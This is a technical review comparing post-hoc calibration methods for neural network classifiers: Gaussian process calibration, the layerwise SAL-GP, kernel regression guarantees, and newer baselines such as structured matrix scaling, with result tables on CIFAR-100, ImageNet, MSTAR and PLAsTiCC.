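Sharing one function between the classes makes the method workable with little data. With 1,000 held-out images and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, there is about one image per class, which is far too few to fit a separate function for each. With a shared function, every image contributes 1,000 logits to the same fit. However, the method cannot correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs at the same logit.

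The prior mean is g(z) = z, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. If a classifier outputs probabilities instead of logits, the mean is ln z, because the softmax of the log-probabilities returns the original probabilities. The prior thus assumes that the classifier is already calibrated, and any correction has to come from evidence in the held-out images. Wenger and colleagues credit this assumption for the method's good behaviour on networks that needed little correction.

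A Gaussian process layer drifts towards equal probabilities far from the data, whereas the correcting process returns to the network's original probabilities. If an unusual image produces a larger logit than any held-out image did, the method therefore leaves the network's probabilities mostly unchanged.

### Inference and cost

The 1,000 ImageNet images supply a million function values, so an exact posterior would need a matrix of a million rows. Wenger and colleagues use variational inference with ten inducing points. They approximate the expected log-probability of each label by a second-order expansion around the mean. With the simplified covariance of their experiments, it becomes

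log p_y − ½ Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) vₖ,

where vₖ is the variance of g(zₖ) and the probabilities p come from the mean of g. Uncertainty about the curve is therefore most harmful where a class probability is near one half.

Fitting took about 260 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 0.3 seconds for temperature scaling. Correcting 10,000 test images took 51 seconds, most of it spent averaging over random draws of g. Using only the mean of g cut this to three seconds and changed the ECE of the 13 ImageNet networks by at most 0.0007. The posterior variance, the usual reason for choosing a Gaussian process, contributed almost nothing to the benefit, which came from the shape of the curve.

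Accuracy stays the same if the curve always rises, but the method does not enforce this. On ImageNet, accuracy changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. The largest drop in any experiment was 1.5 points, for a small network that classified tissue scans.

### Results against temperature scaling

Wenger and colleagues took trained convolutional networks, fitted each correction to 1,000 held-out images and averaged the results over ten random splits. They computed ECE with 100 bins on 9,000 test images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

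| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 0.2751 | 0.0365 | 0.0369 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.0664 | 0.0444 | 0.0283 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 190 layers | 0.0717 | 0.0377 | 0.0237 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 0.0377 | 0.0342 | 0.0364 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.0545 | 0.0323 | 0.0283 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 201 layers | 0.0410 | 0.0324 | 0.0367 |
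| ImageNet | Inception v4 | 0.0318 | 0.0462 | 0.0269 |
| ImageNet | PolyNet | 0.0823 | 0.0369 | 0.0283 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-Large | 0.0530 | 0.0516 | 0.0255 |

The Gaussian process had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four of five CIFAR-100 networks and nine of 13 ImageNet networks. Its advantage was largest on the most accurate ImageNet networks, several of which were underconfident. Both methods raised the confidence of one of these, PNASNet-5-Large, but temperature scaling raised it too much on the less certain predictions. Temperature scaling also left Inception v4 worse calibrated than it was without correction.

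These ECEs are close to what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance. If half of 10,000 images fell in the top bin and the rest were spread evenly over the other 99, such a classifier would have an ECE of about 0.02. Values of 0.025 to 0.03 therefore leave little error to remove, while 0.05 reflects real miscalibration. The tables report ECE and accuracy but not Brier score or NLL, so they do not show whether the probabilities improved overall.

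Methods that fit a separate correction for each class failed on ImageNet. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, left a 50-layer ResNet with an ECE of 0.27 and cut its accuracy from 76% to 48%. On two-class problems, the simple methods did as well as the Gaussian process, and Wenger and colleagues recommend them for such problems.

### Over- and underconfidence in one inequality

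The same paper relates calibration to two quantities from research on active learning. Let o be the average confidence on wrong predictions and u the average of one minus the confidence on correct ones. These differ from overconfidence and underconfidence in the usual sense, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have high values of both. The theorem is

|o × P(wrong) − u × P(right)| ≤ ECE.

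The average confidence is o × P(wrong) + (1 − u) × P(right). Subtracting the accuracy, P(right), gives the expression on the left, so that expression is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps at each confidence level, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel, and ECE is at least as large as the overall gap.

In the earlier ECE example of 100 images, 60 have a confidence of 0.95 (51 right) and 40 have a confidence of 0.70 (28 right). Here o is 0.807 and u is 0.139, so the left side is 0.807 × 0.21 − 0.139 × 0.79 = 0.06, which equals the ECE. The two sides are equal because neither group is underconfident. The theorem holds for any classifier, so it is not a reason to prefer a Gaussian process as the correction.

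### Using features from several layers

A correction based on logits cannot distinguish two images with the same logits. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, give the Gaussian process the network's internal features as well. Their method, SAL-GP, predicts the residual

r = c − s,

where s is the network's confidence and c is 1 if its prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The corrected confidence is s plus the predicted residual. A prediction at 0.95 with a predicted residual of −0.10 becomes 0.85, and the predicted class stays the same.

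The inputs are the pooled features of one layer, the confidence s and the number of the layer. The kernel adds a part shared by all layers to a part that applies only when two inputs come from the same layer:

k = k_shared + δ × k_layer,

with δ equal to 1 for the same layer and 0 otherwise. Lee and Kim compare this with Gaussian processes that see only one layer. They test two versions, "multi-layer" and "hierarchical", and the multi-layer version is the one they recommend.

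Three of the four networks classify radar images of military vehicles from the MSTAR dataset. The training images have a depression angle of 15° and the test images 17° or 30°, so the data shift slightly. The fourth is a recurrent network for PLAsTiCC, a set of simulated measurements of changing brightness in the night sky, whose test set includes classes missing from training. In the table, the single-layer column gives the result for the layer with the lowest test ECE, and the multi-layer column gives the result for the better way of pooling features. A user could not make either choice without test labels.

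| Network and test accuracy | Measure | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Best single-layer GP | Multi-layer GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 97.9% | ECE | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| | NLL | 0.080 | 0.512 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| All-convolutional, 76.4% | ECE | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| | NLL | 1.247 | 1.045 | 1.272 | 1.401 |
| ResNet, 18 layers, 92.8% | ECE | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
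| | NLL | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Recurrent (PLAsTiCC), 30.4% | ECE | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.165 |
| | NLL | 2.181 | 1.965 | 2.198 | 2.135 |

SAL-GP does better on ECE but mostly not on NLL. On the all-convolutional network, the multi-layer Gaussian process halved the ECE but raised the NLL, and it raised the Brier score from 0.406 to 0.409. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE but improved the NLL and Brier score. On PLAsTiCC, temperature scaling again had the better NLL and Brier score.

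Lee and Kim present stability as the main advantage of the multi-layer version, since nobody knows in advance which single layer will work best. Their results only partly support this. On the small network, the multi-layer version reached 0.008 with average pooling but 0.014 with max pooling, which was worse than no correction. On the ResNet with average pooling, every single-layer process beat the multi-layer version.

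The variance is also hard to interpret. Once the confidence is known, the residual can take only two values, one for a right prediction and one for a wrong one, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The multi-layer process had an average variance of 0.62 for the all-convolutional network with average pooling, which is possible because it models a yes-or-no outcome as Gaussian.

Lee and Kim describe fitting the Gaussian process to the training data, which loses much of the advantage of correcting a finished network. The small network classified all its training images correctly, so every residual there was 1 − s, which is never negative. A process fitted to these residuals can learn to raise confidence, but its training data contain no confident mistakes.

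Fitting the temperature on held-out images does not help either if the images are too easy. The small network also classified every validation image correctly, so lowering the temperature kept reducing the validation NLL. The fitted temperature was 0.03, which multiplies the logits by about 32 and explains the poor NLL of temperature scaling in the table's first rows.

### Newer kernel methods and stronger rivals

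Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a guarantee on smooth calibration error for related corrections in the two-class case. They study kernel logistic regression and kernel ridge regression, whose prediction has the same form as a Gaussian process's posterior mean plus a constant. Smooth calibration error is computed without bins, by multiplying the gap Y − f(X) between label and prediction by a slowly varying function of f(X) and finding the largest average that any such function gives.

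The proof relies on the model being able to represent its own prediction plus any smooth function of that prediction. The best fit then already includes every such correction that reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Fujisawa and Futami show that a model with the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), has this ability when the input is a single number, as it is when correcting a two-class score. The ability is lost when the Laplace kernel has more than one input, and the radial basis function kernel never provides it. For those cases they prove a guarantee that improves more slowly with the amount of data.

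For a kernel with a maximum of 1 and a perfectly optimised fit, the main terms of the bound for ridge regression are

√λ + 30/√(nλ),

where n is the number of held-out examples and λ the strength of the penalty. With n = 1,000, the best λ gives a bound of about 1.9, but the error can never exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 0.1 takes more than 100 million examples. The theorem therefore explains why the error should shrink with more data, but gives no useful number for a realistic held-out set. In their experiments with small networks on driving scenes and tissue scans, the error did fall consistently as the held-out set grew.

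Temperature scaling is no longer the strongest baseline. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, ranking them by how much they reduced the Brier score. A correction that uses only the network's outputs cannot reduce refinement error, so any drop must come from better calibration. SAL-GP also uses features and could in principle improve refinement, so its higher Brier scores are stronger evidence against it.

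Structured matrix scaling performed best in 20 image experiments with several classes, winning almost 95% of its comparisons with other methods, while the uncorrected network won fewer than 20%. It fits a full linear map between log-probabilities, with penalties that depend on the number of images and classes. Plain matrix scaling has the same number of parameters but overfitted and hardly improved on a single temperature. Berta and colleagues conclude that suitable regularisation matters more than the number of parameters, which is consistent with Wenger and colleagues' explanation for their prior mean.

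The benchmark does not include a Gaussian process. The most similar method it includes is a kernel smoother, which averages the labels of held-out examples with similar predictions. On one large group of multi-class tabular datasets, the smoother did worse than no correction. This may be because it has no prior that pulls it back towards the original probabilities, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

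### How much held-out data, and does the correction survive a shift?

Temperature scaling needs the least data because it estimates one number. In Wenger and colleagues' main comparison, the shared curve worked with 1,000 images, even for 1,000 classes. They used a smaller set, of 250 examples, only in an active learning experiment that did not include temperature scaling. The shared curve's prior mean should protect it when data are scarce, since a curve with little evidence stays close to the network's own probabilities. A process on internal features should need more images because it has to learn a function of many inputs. All of these methods need labelled images that could otherwise be used for training.

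Like a single temperature, a curve on the logits gives a blurred photograph and a sharp one the same correction whenever their logits are the same, which is a weakness under distribution shift. Wenger and colleagues tested only images from the same source as the held-out set. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a classifier corrected this way can still be confidently wrong after a shift.

SAL-GP could respond to a shift because it takes the features as input, and on PLAsTiCC it reduced ECE more than temperature scaling did. The remaining ECE of 0.165 is still large. The problem is hard because overconfidence on test images can be almost undetectable from validation images. The all-convolutional network, for example, had an accuracy of 98.6% on validation images and 76.4% on test images, so the temperature fitted on the validation set was only 1.23.

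*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes energy-based calibration, which adds the missing information. The method gives each image its own temperature, based on −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a quantity that reflects the overall level of the logits. Fitting it requires the ordinary held-out set and a second one of images unrelated to the task. Neither Wenger and colleagues nor Lee and Kim gave their Gaussian processes such a second set.
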